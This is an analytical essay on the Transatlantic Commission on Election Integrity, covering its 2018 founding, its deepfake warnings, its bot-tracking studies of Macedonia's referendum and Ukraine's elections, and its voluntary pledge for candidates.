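# Michael Chertoff and the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity on deepfakes and disinformation

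## The founding of the commission in 2018

Michael Chertoff, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former Secretary General of NATO, launched the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity (TCEI) in Washington on 11 May 2018. They co-chair the commission, which is a private body. Its purpose is to help democracies in Europe and North America resist foreign election interference, meaning covert or deceptive action by another state or its agents to affect an election or public trust in it.

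Chertoff headed the Department of Homeland Security from 2005 to 2009, under President George W. Bush. Rasmussen was prime minister of Denmark from 2001 to 2009 and then led NATO until 2014. After leaving NATO he founded a consultancy, Rasmussen Global, according to the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's biography *Anders Fogh Rasmussen*. In 2017 he founded the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes democracy and holds the annual Copenhagen summit. The foundation also convenes the commission, as the Atlantic Council noted in *An Alliance of Democracies* (2021).

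Disinformation is false or misleading material spread in any medium with intent to deceive. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. In *Our elections are still not secure*, a joint article from autumn 2018, Rasmussen and Chertoff traced the notoriety of deepfakes to the start of that year, when people used the technology to put celebrities' faces on the bodies of adult film actors. A deepfake can carry disinformation, but it can also be a joke or a demonstration, and plenty of disinformation involves no AI. The Russian operations that led to the commission did not use deepfakes.

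### Russia and the 2016 election

Those operations targeted the 2016 US presidential election. Robert Mueller investigated them as a special counsel for the Justice Department. In *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election*, Mueller (2019) concluded that the Russian government had interfered "in sweeping and systematic fashion", principally in two ways. The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organisation widely known as a troll farm, ran a social media campaign that favoured Donald Trump and disparaged Hillary Clinton. It had begun targeting the US as early as 2014, and it used Facebook, Twitter, bots (accounts run by software) and political rallies. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, broke into the computers of the Clinton campaign and Democratic Party committees and released what it stole, partly through WikiLeaks. The GRU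 also tried to break into computer systems used to administer the election. Mueller did not establish that members of the Trump campaign had conspired or coordinated with Russia.

The commission started ten months before Mueller's report, so its founders had to rely on the conclusion of the US intelligence agencies. As VOA summarised it in *Transatlantic Commission to Focus on Election Meddling*, the agencies had concluded that Vladimir Putin personally directed a campaign to undermine US democracy and help Trump win. Russia and the Trump campaign denied this. Later reviews have largely supported the agencies. Jalonick and Tucker of the Associated Press reported in April 2020 that a bipartisan Senate report had affirmed the agencies' conclusions. In May 2025 John Ratcliffe, CIA director in Trump's second administration, ordered the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community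 Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025). The reviewers criticised the procedure behind the assessment, but they judged the assessment "defensible" overall and found no reason to retract the claim that Putin had aspired to help Trump, as The Japan Times (2025) reported.

The subject is still an active issue in American politics. ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors subpoenaed Brennan in September 2026. They are examining whether officials who had investigated Trump, including over the 2016 election, conspired against him. Whether Russia interfered in that election is a separate question, and the commission's starting premise that it did has held up.

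### From a phone call to Copenhagen

In 2017 Joe Biden, who had just left the vice presidency, called for a review of Russian meddling modelled on the 9/11 Commission. Rasmussen telephoned him to say that Europe had the same problem, and the transatlantic commission grew out of that call, according to Bloomberg's *Anti-Hacking Election Group Started by Ex-U.S., European Leaders*. Biden joined as a member, giving the project a senior Democrat alongside its co-chair Chertoff, who had served in a Republican cabinet.

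Chertoff and Rasmussen announced the commission at a press conference in Washington on Friday 11 May 2018. Some published accounts get the founders or the date wrong. Roll Call's *Former NATO, DHS Officials Launch Election Interference Commission* opens by stating that the United States, NATO and the European Union launched the commission. The rest of the article contradicts this, reporting that the foundation created it and that nobody had first checked with the White House or any other government body. The co-chairs' former titles probably caused the confusion. The Berggruen Institute's *The Trans-Atlantic Commission on Election Integrity* places the launch in Copenhagen in June 2018, but that was the commission's first meeting.

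VOA counted 14 members. The founders' joint article implies 15, since it lists the two of them, three named colleagues and "10 other leaders"; either someone joined over the summer or they counted loosely. Besides Biden, the members included:

- Felipe Calderón, former president of Mexico
- Nick Clegg, former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom
- Toomas Hendrik Ilves, former president of Estonia
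- Victor Pinchuk, a Ukrainian businessman and philanthropist
- Eileen Donahoe, head of a digital policy centre at Stanford University
- Tanit Koch, editor in chief of the German newspaper *Bild*
- Jeanne Meserve, a former anchor for ABC and CNN

Most of the politicians on the list had already left office. They could get governments to listen but had no power to make them act.

The commission first met in Copenhagen on 21–22 June, alongside the first Copenhagen Democracy Summit, to which the foundation had invited about 250 people. Members heard from senior intelligence officials and technology experts about where Russian interference might appear next. At the summit Biden called the commission "critical", and Rasmussen promised that it would be a "do tank" as well as a think tank, according to the OSET Foundation's *Recapping the Copenhagen Democracy Summit*.

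On 2 July, the commission issued a statement on the meeting. It recommended working with technology companies against disinformation and setting up task forces to monitor interference in critical elections, beginning with the Western Balkans in 2018 and Ukraine in 2019. The commission also urged the Trump administration to support bipartisan efforts in Congress before the November midterms, The Washington Times (2018) reported. It criticized Europeans for not putting resources where they needed them.

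### Money and independence

Rasmussen Global provided the initial funding. Microsoft then gave $300,000 and technical expertise under its Defending Democracy Program, which it had introduced a month earlier in *Announcing the Defending Democracy Program* (2018). Rasmussen said at the outset that the group would keep raising money. Microsoft continued its support after the launch, and its *Taking further steps to support electoral integrity in Europe* (2019) lists technical expertise, capacity building and funding for the commission.

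At the press conference, Chertoff said, "We don't need permission to establish this commission." He had met some members of Congress but had not yet spoken to the Trump White House about the plans.

No government ran the commission or had to approve it, but that did not make it free of outside interests. The Alliance of Democracies Foundation lists governments among its funders, alongside private sponsors and individuals. Microsoft had a stake in how legislators would treat technology companies, and its programme combined support for new rules on political advertising with self-regulation. The most awkward case involves Ukraine. Rasmussen called the country "ground zero" for Russian meddling and said at the launch that the commission would focus on its 2019 elections. He was then a non-staff adviser to Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, according to *Election meddling to become more sophisticated,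 forum hears* in The Irish Times, and Poroshenko stood for re-election that year. None of this proves that anyone bent the commission's work to suit a funder or a client, but it is a reason to seek independent support for the commission's claims, particularly those about Ukraine.

### What the commission set out to do

Chertoff and Rasmussen named three kinds of meddling at the launch. Roll Call listed them as manipulation of social media, tampering with "social infrastructure" and the leaking of classified documents. Bloomberg reported that Chertoff warned of attacks on election systems, the release of stolen documents and manipulation of social media. Bloomberg's wording is more likely to be accurate, because the documents Russia released in 2016 came from a campaign and a party and were not state secrets.

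All three items on the commission's May list had a precedent in 2016, and the list did not include deepfakes. The statement of 2 July faulted governments for preparing for "the last disinformation campaign, rather than the next", a criticism that would have applied fairly well to the May list. It also predicted that the spread of technology would make it easy for everyone to sow confusion and distrust. By the autumn, the founders were writing about deepfakes by name.

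The commission explained its own reason for existing in terms of three gaps, which it set out for a peace conference in the Paris Peace Forum's *Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity* (2018):

- **The partisan gap.** Parties in the United States and in Europe could not agree on a response. The founders' joint article gives an example: Congress had eight election bills before it, most of them bipartisan, and little prospect of passing any soon.
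- **The transatlantic gap.** Europe and America approached interference differently. The EU had already taken some policy steps, and the commission wanted a way for the two sides to work together.
- **The gap between policymakers, civil society and technology groups.** The commission planned to test new tools on the ground with technologists and local groups, while its better-known members pressed governments from above.

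The calendar supplied the urgency. The founders counted more than 20 elections in Western democracies before the US presidential election of November 2020, among them the US midterms, the European Parliament elections and the two votes in Ukraine. (The exact scope shifted from speech to speech, and sometimes took in Mexico.)

### Chertoff's case at the launch

Chertoff argued that Russia and others who had meddled before had no "reason to stop now". The argument is that a government that benefits from interference and suffers little for it will continue until someone imposes heavier penalties. Rasmussen went further that November, saying that the Kremlin had interfered in close to ten elections in two years "with impunity". That was an overstatement, since the United States had imposed sanctions on Russia in December 2016. Chertoff's argument requires only that the penalties had been too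 light to deter further interference.

He also took a broad view of interference. He told VOA that Russia had been trying to influence elections in Eastern and Central Europe for seven or eight years, partly online and partly with money. He cited a Russian loan that had kept French nationalist leader Marine Le Pen's party afloat, and business investors who had helped Russia get into a country and build pro-Russian attitudes there. Neither the loan nor the use of investors fits easily under the three headings from the press conference.

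Besides Russia, Chertoff named President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, who he said had tried to influence Turks living abroad and, through them, politics in other countries. The example supports his claim that the problem was general, but he gave no details. They matter because a president who openly tells emigrants how to vote is doing something different from a troll farm that hides who is speaking.

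Chertoff wanted the United States to keep its channels to Moscow open, as it had at the height of the Cold War. This put him closer to Trump, whose outreach to Russia was then drawing heavy criticism, than one might expect from a co-chair of the commission. He also wanted the country to take a firm line against misbehaviour "by the Russians or anybody else", with "vigorous and measured" responses that would deter as well as push back. He wanted ways to identify and punish meddlers, but he did not list penalties or explain how they would go beyond the sanctions already in place.

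### The charge of hypocrisy

The founders spoke to the Anglo-American Press Association in Paris on 12 November 2018 and played a fake broadcast in Trump's voice. According to Graves (2018), in *Ex-NATO chief, former U.S. Homeland launch campaign against election meddling*, Rasmussen named Iran and North Korea as other countries that invested in meddling. The reporter from The Irish Times then asked whether the CIA hadn't been interfering in foreign elections for decades.

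Chertoff conceded the point for the 1950s. "It's now 70 years later," he said, and he did not think that in recent history the US had hacked into systems to spread embarrassing material about candidates, or posed as Russians on social media. Rasmussen instead described a struggle between freedom and democracy on one side and oppression and dictatorship on the other. Another journalist asked how credible that would sound to a Palestinian who watched the US support Israeli settlements, or to an Egyptian living under Abdel Fattah al-Sisi. Rasmussen replied that democracies had at times allied with autocracies against a greater evil.

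Chertoff's reply answers part of the charge. If he was right about recent practice, Russia and the US did act differently in 2018, and a country that has given up a tactic may fairly object when others use it. But the question was about decades, and he skipped the years between the 1950s and "recent history". His denial covered only the two methods used in 2016, hacking with leaks and fake social media identities. In May he had counted loans to parties and strategic investment as interference when Russia was behind them, so by that standard he should also have addressed American money in his answer to the journalists. He gave no evidence for his denial and hedged it with "I don't think".

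Past American interference would not make Russian interference any less real, or give voters in France or Ukraine less reason to want protection from it. But the charge is relevant to whether people outside the Western alliance had reason to trust a former US cabinet secretary on the subject. Chertoff's best answer was probably to apply to his own country the line he had taken in May against misbehaviour by "anybody else".

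Chertoff handled the last exchange less well. A journalist cited a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 38 per cent of respondents across 30 countries called the US a major threat to their country, while about three in ten named China or Russia. Chertoff replied that this was exactly the view the Russians had been trying to propagate. They may have been, but the survey does not show why people held that view, and American foreign policy alone could explain it.

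## Early deepfake warnings and the tracking of online campaigns, 2018–2020

In November 2018, the founders played a fake broadcast in Paris in which Donald Trump's voice announced a nuclear war. The voice said that he had ordered a pre-emptive strike on Russia and that Russian missiles were on their way, and it told Americans to "make peace with God". The Irish Times reported that a data scientist had run two hours of Trump's recorded speech through an algorithm, which then read a pre-written script in his voice.

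Rasmussen told the journalists that making a fake video still took sophisticated editing skills and a voice actor. He estimated that within two years people would be able to make one "from the comfort of a living room", with computers animating the face and copying the voice. Software had already replaced the voice actor in the Paris clip, but the face was harder to fake.

Rasmussen made a second forecast on 30 November at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, where he appeared with Chertoff and Allan Rock, a former Canadian justice minister who had just joined the commission. He said deepfakes would be "convincing enough by the time of the 2020 presidential election" and spoke of artificial intelligence "flooding the Internet" with realistic fake videos. HSToday, a homeland security news site with Chertoff on its editorial board, attributed the 2020 forecast to both Rasmussen and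 Chertoff. Rasmussen was the one who made it, although he referred to "our estimates".

Some of these predictions can come true without the others. For example, a fake may be good enough to fool people while only specialists can make it, and a tool that anyone can use may still play no part in an election.

### Chertoff at the Hudson Institute

Chertoff gave no dates, but he explained that software collects thousands or hundreds of thousands of images of a well-known person, along with video interviews, and uses them to create a fabricated figure that can be made to say something very damaging. By that account, the people with the most footage in circulation were the easiest to fake, which in 2018 meant presidents and film stars. He added that the Defense Department had long known of the threat and that its research agency, DARPA, was paying universities to develop software to counter it.

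His more original point was that the Russians had "quite cleverly" understood that mainstream outlets will often amplify a story once someone has put it into circulation. Editors can't ignore it because it is newsworthy, and they are drawn to it because such stories bring in viewers and therefore revenue. Social media companies also earn money from these stories. None of this depends on AI, and it applied to the stolen emails of 2016 as much as to any future video. It also complicates plans to warn the public through the press, since a warning about a fake spreads word of it.

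Chertoff called the contest an "information conflict". He was reluctant to call it "warfare" because that word is "very particular in terms of what it means". He did not elaborate, but the distinction matters because a state that calls a troll farm's posts an act of war raises the question of whether it may respond with force. He still wanted governments to treat the problem as a significant national security priority, and he compared the task to building responses to new tools during the Cold War.

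### Labels, demonstrations and fellowships

In their joint article that autumn, Rasmussen and Chertoff proposed technical tools and public awareness as remedies for deepfakes. The commission was working with ASI Data Science, a data consulting company, on a tool to warn users when a clip might be fake. The warning might appear in the title or as a watermark across the picture. The founders meant the tool for people watching videos on sites like YouTube and for journalists checking a clip before passing it on.

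The partnership's visible product was another fake. At the Copenhagen Democracy Summit in June 2019, the audience watched what seemed to be a surprise video call from Trump, who chatted with the moderator, commission member Jeanne Meserve. ASI Data Science, by then renamed Faculty, had made the video with two AI models. The first learned Trump's voice from many hours of speeches matched with transcripts, which took weeks on a powerful computer. An actor then lip-synced to the resulting audio, and the second model transferred the actor's movements to Trump's head and torso. Faculty's *Donald Trump video highlights deepfake threat at Copenhagen Democracy Summit* (2019) calls awareness the most powerful defence. It says the company was helping the foundation to "explore" detection, but mentions no working label.

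In December 2019 the commission took on two fellows from the Aspen Institute's Tech Policy Hub, which trains technologists in policy work. The Hub's first class of 15 had already written memos on preventing deepfakes, and two of those memos led to the fellowships. Erica Greene, a software engineer, was to study how platforms could design their products to limit the harm from malicious posts. Ora Tanner, a doctoral researcher in instructional technology, was to work on teaching the public and democratic institutions about the risk. Both were to develop recommendations before the next Copenhagen summit, in June 2020, according to the Aspen Institute's *Transatlantic Commission taps Aspen Tech Policy Hub fellows to fight deepfakes* (2019). Rasmussen used the occasion to warn again about deepfakes, saying they were ready to multiply the effects of election interference "beyond imagination".

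### How the tracking tool worked

The commission had meanwhile put a different tool to use, and this one looked for bots. It worked in stages:

1. An algorithm scanned public social media data on a country's politics.
2. It measured how fast new accounts were appearing and what share of comments came from automated accounts, along with other numerical signs typical of disinformation.
3. Analysts read the messages that the automated accounts were spreading and considered their style, tone and content.
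4. If the numbers and the reading both pointed to a campaign, the commission alerted the public, the media and the government.

In a 2019 study of Ukraine, the commission defined a bot as an unverified account that tweeted more than 30 times a day, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bi-Partisan Commission Detects Russian Misinformation Effort in Ukraine*. Under this rule, an unverified person who tweeted 31 times a day would be counted as a bot, while a program that posted 20 times would be missed. If the commission applied the same rule in Macedonia the year before, its bot count there probably included some human users.

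### Macedonia's referendum

Macedonia voted on 30 September 2018 on an agreement with Greece to rename the country North Macedonia, which would end a Greek veto on its joining NATO and the European Union. A few days before the vote, the commission said it had detected a "concerted effort" to suppress turnout. The number of bots posting on Twitter had grown over the previous 50 days, and both new and existing bots had become more active in the last week. They were sharing posts by opposition parties and politicians who wanted a boycott. The commission also reported evidence of covert funding from individuals in Greece and Macedonia, but it could not say where the online campaign came from (RFE/RL, *Group Says It Detected Campaign To Suppress Voter Turnout In Macedonia*).

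After the vote, Rasmussen and Chertoff wrote that the bots had made up 10 per cent of the national Twitter conversation, a higher share than in the recent Mexican and Italian elections. Turnout was 37 per cent, below the 50 per cent threshold. They claimed that the tweets, together with Facebook pages carrying the same messages, had "most likely contributed" to that figure.

Other researchers confirmed the commission's basic observation that somebody was inflating the boycott. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) examined about 23,800 posts using the boycott hashtag in early September and reported in *#ElectionWatch* that 80.9 per cent were retweets, a sign of heavy amplification with little original content. Observers from the OSCE's Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) found boycott accounts that were created in the months before the vote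 and posted about nothing else.

The article's data can't establish the effect on turnout, though. They show that accounts classed as bots multiplied and pushed a message, but not how many voters saw it or how many of those would otherwise have voted. A survey of the same voters before and after the campaign, or a comparison of similar towns with different exposure, might have given some evidence of the effect, but the founders' article cites neither. Causation could also run partly the other way, because a popular boycott will itself generate a lot of Twitter traffic.

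### Why turnout fell short

Much of the explanation lies in the rules. The threshold came to 903,169 votes, a number that some Macedonians considered unrealistic, according to Kosovo 2.0. Only 666,344 people voted, about 237,000 too few. Of these, 91.5 per cent voted in favour. An opponent who turned up to vote No would have helped the government reach the threshold, so staying at home was the better tactic for anyone who disliked the deal, deceived or not. European guidelines on referendums advise against turnout thresholds because they treat people who abstain as if they had voted No, ODIHR (2019) noted in its final report. (The founders described the threshold as necessary for a valid result. The law was unclear on whether it applied to a consultative vote, and the government had said it would go ahead regardless.)

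Prominent supporters also backed the boycott openly. Seventy-two civic associations and two small parties campaigned for it, and President Gjorge Ivanov announced that he would not vote. ODIHR found that the largest opposition party, VMRO-DPMNE, took no official position, and its leader told citizens to follow their conscience. But *Referendum in Macedonia without a conclusive outcome* (2018), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that the party used its strong local branches to tell people not to vote. OSW judged party loyalty the decisive factor, since most government supporters voted and the vast majority of opposition voters stayed away.

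About 600,000 of the 1.8 million people on the voter roll had moved abroad without deregistering, according to an estimate in *Macedonian name change referendum hit by low turnout*, a news report archived by News Sniffer. Turnout among the remaining 1.2 million would be about 55 per cent. Polls shortly before the vote had found that just under 58 per cent of voters intended to take part. The two figures are close enough to make a late collapse in turnout caused by bots unlikely, though the polls may already have reflected some effect of the campaign.

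This calculation depends on the 600,000 figure, and a disappointed government had a strong incentive to blame the roll. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) agrees in *Referendum in Macedonia on the Country's Name* (2018) that outdated lists made turnout look lower than it was. ODIHR is more cautious. It found long-standing faults in the registration data, but the people it interviewed did not name the list's accuracy as a major concern. Even if the roll included only 300,000 emigrants, turnout among residents would still have been about 44 per cent.

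Sources disagree about how far the online campaign spread. Television was the main source of political news in the country, and Facebook was the dominant social network. ODIHR concluded that traditional broadcasters did not pick up the disinformation, and it cited an analysis by the news aggregator Time.mk suggesting that a small group of Twitter users had been sharing the same material without reaching a wider audience. *Alexander the Bot*, by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), instead describes scare stories reaching mainstream news, including a false claim that NATO training would poison people near an army base with depleted uranium. The defence minister reportedly spent a week denying it. BIRN's experts attributed the low turnout "in part" to computational propaganda.

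The German Marshall Fund's *How Disinformation Harmed the Referendum in Macedonia* goes further and argues that disinformation made many people boycott. It cites the two-thirds of eligible voters who did not vote, but that group includes emigrants, opposition loyalists and people who never vote. Some of the campaign's most popular material was not deceptive. One running joke, described in the China-CEE Institute's *Weekly Briefing, Vol. 11, No. 1 (MK), October 2018* (2018), was that 30 September was a day for making ajvar, a traditional pepper paste.

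The online campaign may well have kept some people at home, but no one has shown that it "most likely" did. Before the vote, DFRLab said it was unclear whether the campaign would change behaviour, and that was still the right judgment afterwards.

Rasmussen also went beyond the evidence on who was responsible. In a passage about Russia in Paris, he listed Macedonia among the votes since 2016 in which "we saw interference". The commission had admitted about six weeks earlier that it could not locate the campaign's origin. BIRN later traced the boycott hashtag to three people: Goran Kostovski, a marketing worker from Skopje who tweeted as "Cheese"; a blogger friend of his; and a Macedonian web developer in Norway. Kostovski said that the movement had received several thousand euros from the leader of a nationalist organisation with members abroad, and admitted using automation early on. BIRN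 found that his account averaged almost 110 actions a day and classed it as a "cyborg", run partly by a person and partly by software. A tool that sorts accounts into bots and humans would handle such an account badly.

Macedonians at home and abroad built the boycott campaign, but Russia also played a part. A Washington columnist for the Russian state agency Sputnik had started the uranium story, and Denkovski (2020), in *Infodemics, a snap election, and a (lukewarm) Western welcome*, found that Russia made use of the campaign once it had gained traction. The campaign failed to stop the name change, which parliament approved by a two-thirds majority in January 2019.

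### The Ukrainian Election Task Force

The commission's work on Ukraine was broader and relied less on counting bots. On 14 September 2018, at a conference in Kyiv, it launched the Ukrainian Election Task Force with the Atlantic Council and commission member Victor Pinchuk's foundation. Rasmussen expected Moscow to use "the full playbook", in which he included cyberattacks, assassinations, disinformation and conventional attacks in eastern Ukraine. Rasmussen, who was then still advising President Poroshenko, one of the candidates, promised in Yalta European Strategy's *Ukraine Elections Task Force launched to prevent meddling* (2018) that the task force would be politically neutral and act as a referee.

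David Kramer, a former US assistant secretary of state, led the task force, which had three monitoring teams:

- **Kinetic.** The Razumkov Centre, a Ukrainian think tank, tracked military action, sabotage and other violence that a foreign power appeared to have ordered or inspired.
- **Cyber.** Laura Galante of the Atlantic Council and two Ukrainian experts followed attacks on computer systems.
- **Disinformation.** Jakub Kalenský, who had run the EU's work on the subject, led a team that began with Russian television. The Ukrainian group Detector Media monitored the main shows every week, and the fact-checkers at StopFake then traced the same messages online.

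The task force published its findings in May 2019, after Volodymyr Zelensky had beaten Poroshenko by a huge margin. It concluded that Russia had interfered, but not enough to affect the outcome or the voting. Kramer's teams recorded Russia's capture of three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait in November 2018, a series of similar arson attacks on churches, and many small cyber incidents. They found no major cyberattack and no rise in violence during the two-month campaign. Russian media mostly claimed that the election was rigged and did not strongly promote any candidate, although they probably attacked Poroshenko the most.

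That conclusion deserves some weight because it was not what the project's founders had expected. The Atlantic Council's *Foreign Interference in Ukraine's Democracy* itself adds one qualification. Russia's occupation of Crimea and parts of the Donbas had in effect disenfranchised about 4.8 million people, some 16 per cent of the electorate. The task force called the war and the occupation the most blatant interference of all, and no social media tool would have detected either.

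The task force had no dedicated monitoring of social media, although the commission had its own social media tool. DFRLab was to watch the online debate alongside the task force, according to the Victor Pinchuk Foundation's *Ukrainian Election Task Force* (2018). The task force's report cites The New York Times for a new Russian tactic of looking for Ukrainians willing to sell their Facebook accounts, then using those accounts for political advertisements and false stories. A search for newly created accounts would miss these older ones.

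The commission studied Twitter again before Ukraine's parliamentary elections that summer and found that bot activity in the debate on Ukrainian politics had risen by 33 per cent within two weeks at the end of May. Six suspected bots, some of them impersonating the Russian and Ukrainian presidents, were at the centre of a network of thousands of accounts, mostly based in Russia. By the 30-tweet rule, 35.6 per cent of the network was automated. The Free Beacon's reporter found that the core accounts still active tweeted constantly but that almost nobody responded. The commission had better grounds for pointing to Russia than it had in Macedonia, but there was even less sign that the bots had any effect.

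### Deepfakes and the 2020 US election

The 2020 US election, which Rasmussen had named as the test, passed without a flood of deepfakes. Current and former officials told CNN (2024) that operatives working for China and Iran had prepared AI-generated fakes aimed at US voters in the closing weeks of the campaign. CNN reported that the National Security Agency had collected the intelligence. The operatives never released the fakes, perhaps because they feared exposure, doubted the quality or had easier methods available.

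Influence campaigns could also use cheaper methods than deepfakes. The Jerusalem Post reported that US intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia used allies of Trump to spread misleading or unsubstantiated allegations against Joe Biden, one of the commission's original members, and that Iran ran a covert campaign to undercut Trump. This was much closer to what Chertoff had described at the Hudson Institute, getting a story into circulation and letting others repeat it, than to the wave of synthetic video Rasmussen had warned about.

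Rasmussen's forecast of what deepfakes would be capable of was fairly accurate. The Copenhagen video of June 2019 came more than a year before his deadline, and Faculty judged at the time that well-organised groups with a little money could already make fakes that were hard to tell from reality. His living-room forecast was premature, since Faculty's video had taken an actor and weeks of computing. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, gives difficulty in getting access to AI as one of four reasons why there were no harmful political deepfakes in 2020. Rasmussen's forecast of how deepfakes would be used was wrong for that election, and they became a regular feature of campaigns only some years later.

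Meneses's other three reasons are more active social networks, new laws and a better-informed public. He argues that the many warnings since 2018 helped bring these about. If he is right, the commission can claim a small share of the credit for its own forecast not coming true. The argument is hard to test, because the same could be said of any warning that goes unfulfilled. The Chinese and Iranian fakes also show that the warnings did not deter everyone. Meneses cautions against assuming that what worked in the United States in 2020 would work elsewhere.

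## The pledge for candidates and the codes that followed

The commission also tried to change how candidates themselves behaved. On 16 February 2019, on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference, Biden and Rasmussen launched the Pledge for Election Integrity, a voluntary promise by candidates and parties not to use certain deceptive tactics. Signatures went into an online registry. The European Parliament elections were three months away, and Rasmussen warned that "malign powers will want to have their say, too", according to RFE/RL's *Ex-V.P. Biden Warns Of Election Interference, Citing Russia*. (RFE/RL and Expatica both took the event for the launch of the commission, which was already nine months old.)

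Eleven members, including Chertoff and Rasmussen, set out the pledge's text and their reasons for it in a letter to The Irish Times, *EU must guard against election meddling*. They argued that meddlers stay ahead of governments because governments must respect citizens' rights when they act against disinformation, while meddlers don't have to. Foreign powers also try to get candidates to spread their messages, and a candidate can refuse without waiting for a new law. The members pointed to Denmark, where the main parties had agreed to tell one another about foreign attempts to hack them or interfere in the coming election.

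### What signatories promised

The pledge began with a general promise not to "aid and abet" anyone trying to undermine democracy. Five specific commitments followed.

Signatories agreed not to fabricate, use or spread material that was "falsified, fabricated, doxed or stolen". (Doxing is publishing someone's private data without consent.) This commitment was the closest to the events of 2016, since a candidate who exploited emails stolen by the GRU could break it even if the emails were genuine. But it applied only to use "for disinformation or propaganda purposes", so a candidate could claim to be informing the public. It also didn't cover genuine, unstolen information offered by a foreign government, or require candidates to report such an offer.

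The promise on doctored audio, video and images mentioned deepfakes but also covered crude edits. It applied only to fakes that impersonate other candidates, so a signatory could circulate a fake of an election official or a journalist without breaking it, although the ban on fabricated material might still apply. The pledge included no commitment to label AI-made content.

Candidates promised to disclose any bots they used and not to use them against opponents, directly or through proxies. They could still use bots to praise themselves if they disclosed it. *Towards a European Code of Conduct for ethical campaigning* (Butcher and Greubel, 2021) describes two cases from 2019 that show what the pledge covered. Twitter removed a network of bots that Spain's Popular Party had been running to inflate its apparent support. Hiding such a network would have broken the pledge. Britain's Conservatives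 temporarily renamed their Twitter page "Fact Check UK" and posted as if they were an independent voice. The pledge would probably not have stopped this, because it involved no bots and impersonated no candidate.

Candidates also promised to take "active steps" on cybersecurity and to train their staff to recognise attacks. This was the only commitment that required extra work, but it set no minimum, so a single briefing might have been enough.

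The last commitment was to be transparent about where campaign money came from. It set no threshold or deadline and did not forbid foreign money. A party that openly declared a Russian loan, like the one Chertoff had complained about in 2018, would have kept its promise. The pledge did not cover how campaigns spent their money, including on advertising.

### Who signed

Only about 350 people had signed the pledge by November 2021, according to Butcher and Greubel. There seems to be no later independent count. By comparison, about 18,400 candidates stood in the 2024 European Parliament elections alone, according to the European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025).

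Butcher and Greubel do not break the 350 signatories down by country. The Washington Examiner's *Biden pushing back more aggressively against Trump with elections pledge* mentions politicians from Germany, the United Kingdom and Malta, without numbers. The registry limited who could join, because candidates had to pick an election from a short list. In October 2021 the list offered the 2019 European elections and elections in the United States, Georgia, Canada and Germany, and the commission was preparing a version for France. The commission had also appealed to parties, but Butcher and Greubel describe the signatories as individual candidates. They suspect that many other candidates had never heard of the pledge. The Global Democracy Coalition's *The Pledge for Election Integrity* calls it the "golden standard" for parliamentarians, but the signatures seem too few to support that description.

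Georgia shows how a party could support the pledge's aim without adopting its text. Agenda.ge (2020) reported that Rasmussen launched the pledge there online on 30 September 2020, a month before parliamentary elections that he expected Russia to target. He told Georgians that their bid to join NATO would be judged by their will to counter interference, not by how much of it they suffered. At a commission meeting on election integrity, the speaker of parliament, Archil Talakvadze, cited a different code as proof of his Georgian Dream party's good faith. The party had signed that code, which the Central Election Commission had drawn up with international partners (Rustavi 2).

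### Biden's signature

Biden had signed the letter as a member of the commission. He signed the pledge in June 2019, two months after entering the presidential race. Trump had just told ABC's George Stephanopoulos that if a foreign government offered damaging information on an opponent, "I think I'd take it", and that he would not inform the FBI. Trump defended this on Twitter, writing that he talked to foreign governments every day and that calling the FBI about those conversations would be ridiculous. Biden said in a video that Trump was "dead wrong" to think it did not matter whether candidates accepted such material.

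The Washington Examiner wrote that Biden had agreed not to accept compromising information from foreign governments, but none of the five commitments quite forbids that. If a foreign official had handed Trump a true document that nobody had stolen or doxed, Trump could have used it without breaking any of them. Only the general promise not to "aid and abet" might have covered it, and that promise is too vague to be sure. The pledge was therefore weakest on the conduct that prompted Biden to sign it.

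Biden was the pledge's most famous signatory and probably brought it most of its American publicity, but his signature also made it harder to present as neutral. Republicans as well as Democrats had criticised Trump's remarks, which left room for a bipartisan response, and the letter carried the names of Chertoff and John Negroponte, who had both held senior posts under George W. Bush. After June, however, a Republican candidate who signed would have been accepting a text that the leading Democrat was using against the Republican president. It is not known whether this deterred anyone, because no available count separates the American signatories by party. Chatham House, the London policy institute, praised the commission for trying to bridge political divides, but mistakenly called Biden its co-chair.

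### A promise without a penalty

Voluntary pledges tend to attract people who would have behaved well anyway. Butcher and Greubel found that the pledge had no means of enforcement and that radical and populist parties were mostly missing from such initiatives, although three candidates of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) did sign it. A pledge for candidates also doesn't bind a troll farm in St Petersburg or domestic campaign groups outside the parties. In Germany's 2021 election, much of the questionable material came from groups with no official link to a party.

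The usual reply is that a public promise gives others something to judge a candidate by. *Codes of Conduct on the Rise* (2024), published by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, makes this case for codes in general. Signatories can put pressure on one another, journalists and voters get a checklist, and a party that refuses to sign draws attention to itself. PEN America, a free-speech organisation that published its own model pledge in March 2019, adds that commitments can prevent a race to the bottom, in which campaigns feel they have to cheat because others do. The reply on foreign actors is that they often depend on people in the target country to repeat their material, as Chertoff had said of the press, and the pledge was meant to make candidates less willing to do so.

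The reply is sound in principle, but a pledge works only if somebody checks compliance and the public knows the pledge exists. The public did not know about the commission's pledge, and probably nobody checked whether signatories kept it. No rival or journalist, nor the commission itself, is known to have cited it against a signatory. All 350 signatories may have kept their word, but without monitoring, nobody could tell whether they had done so or had simply forgotten the pledge.

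The commission presented candidates with a finished pledge, which may also explain the low numbers. In the Netherlands, the interior ministry invited the parties to draft a code on online political advertising before the 2021 election, with International IDEA as a neutral broker. Eleven of the 13 parties in parliament signed, along with Facebook, Google, Snapchat and TikTok. In Germany, 22 civil society groups presented the parties with a finished code that year. The parties declined to sign it, although several published their own. France's ruling party proposed joint pledges in 2021 but ended up making them alone. International IDEA concludes that parties are reluctant to accept standards that others have written.

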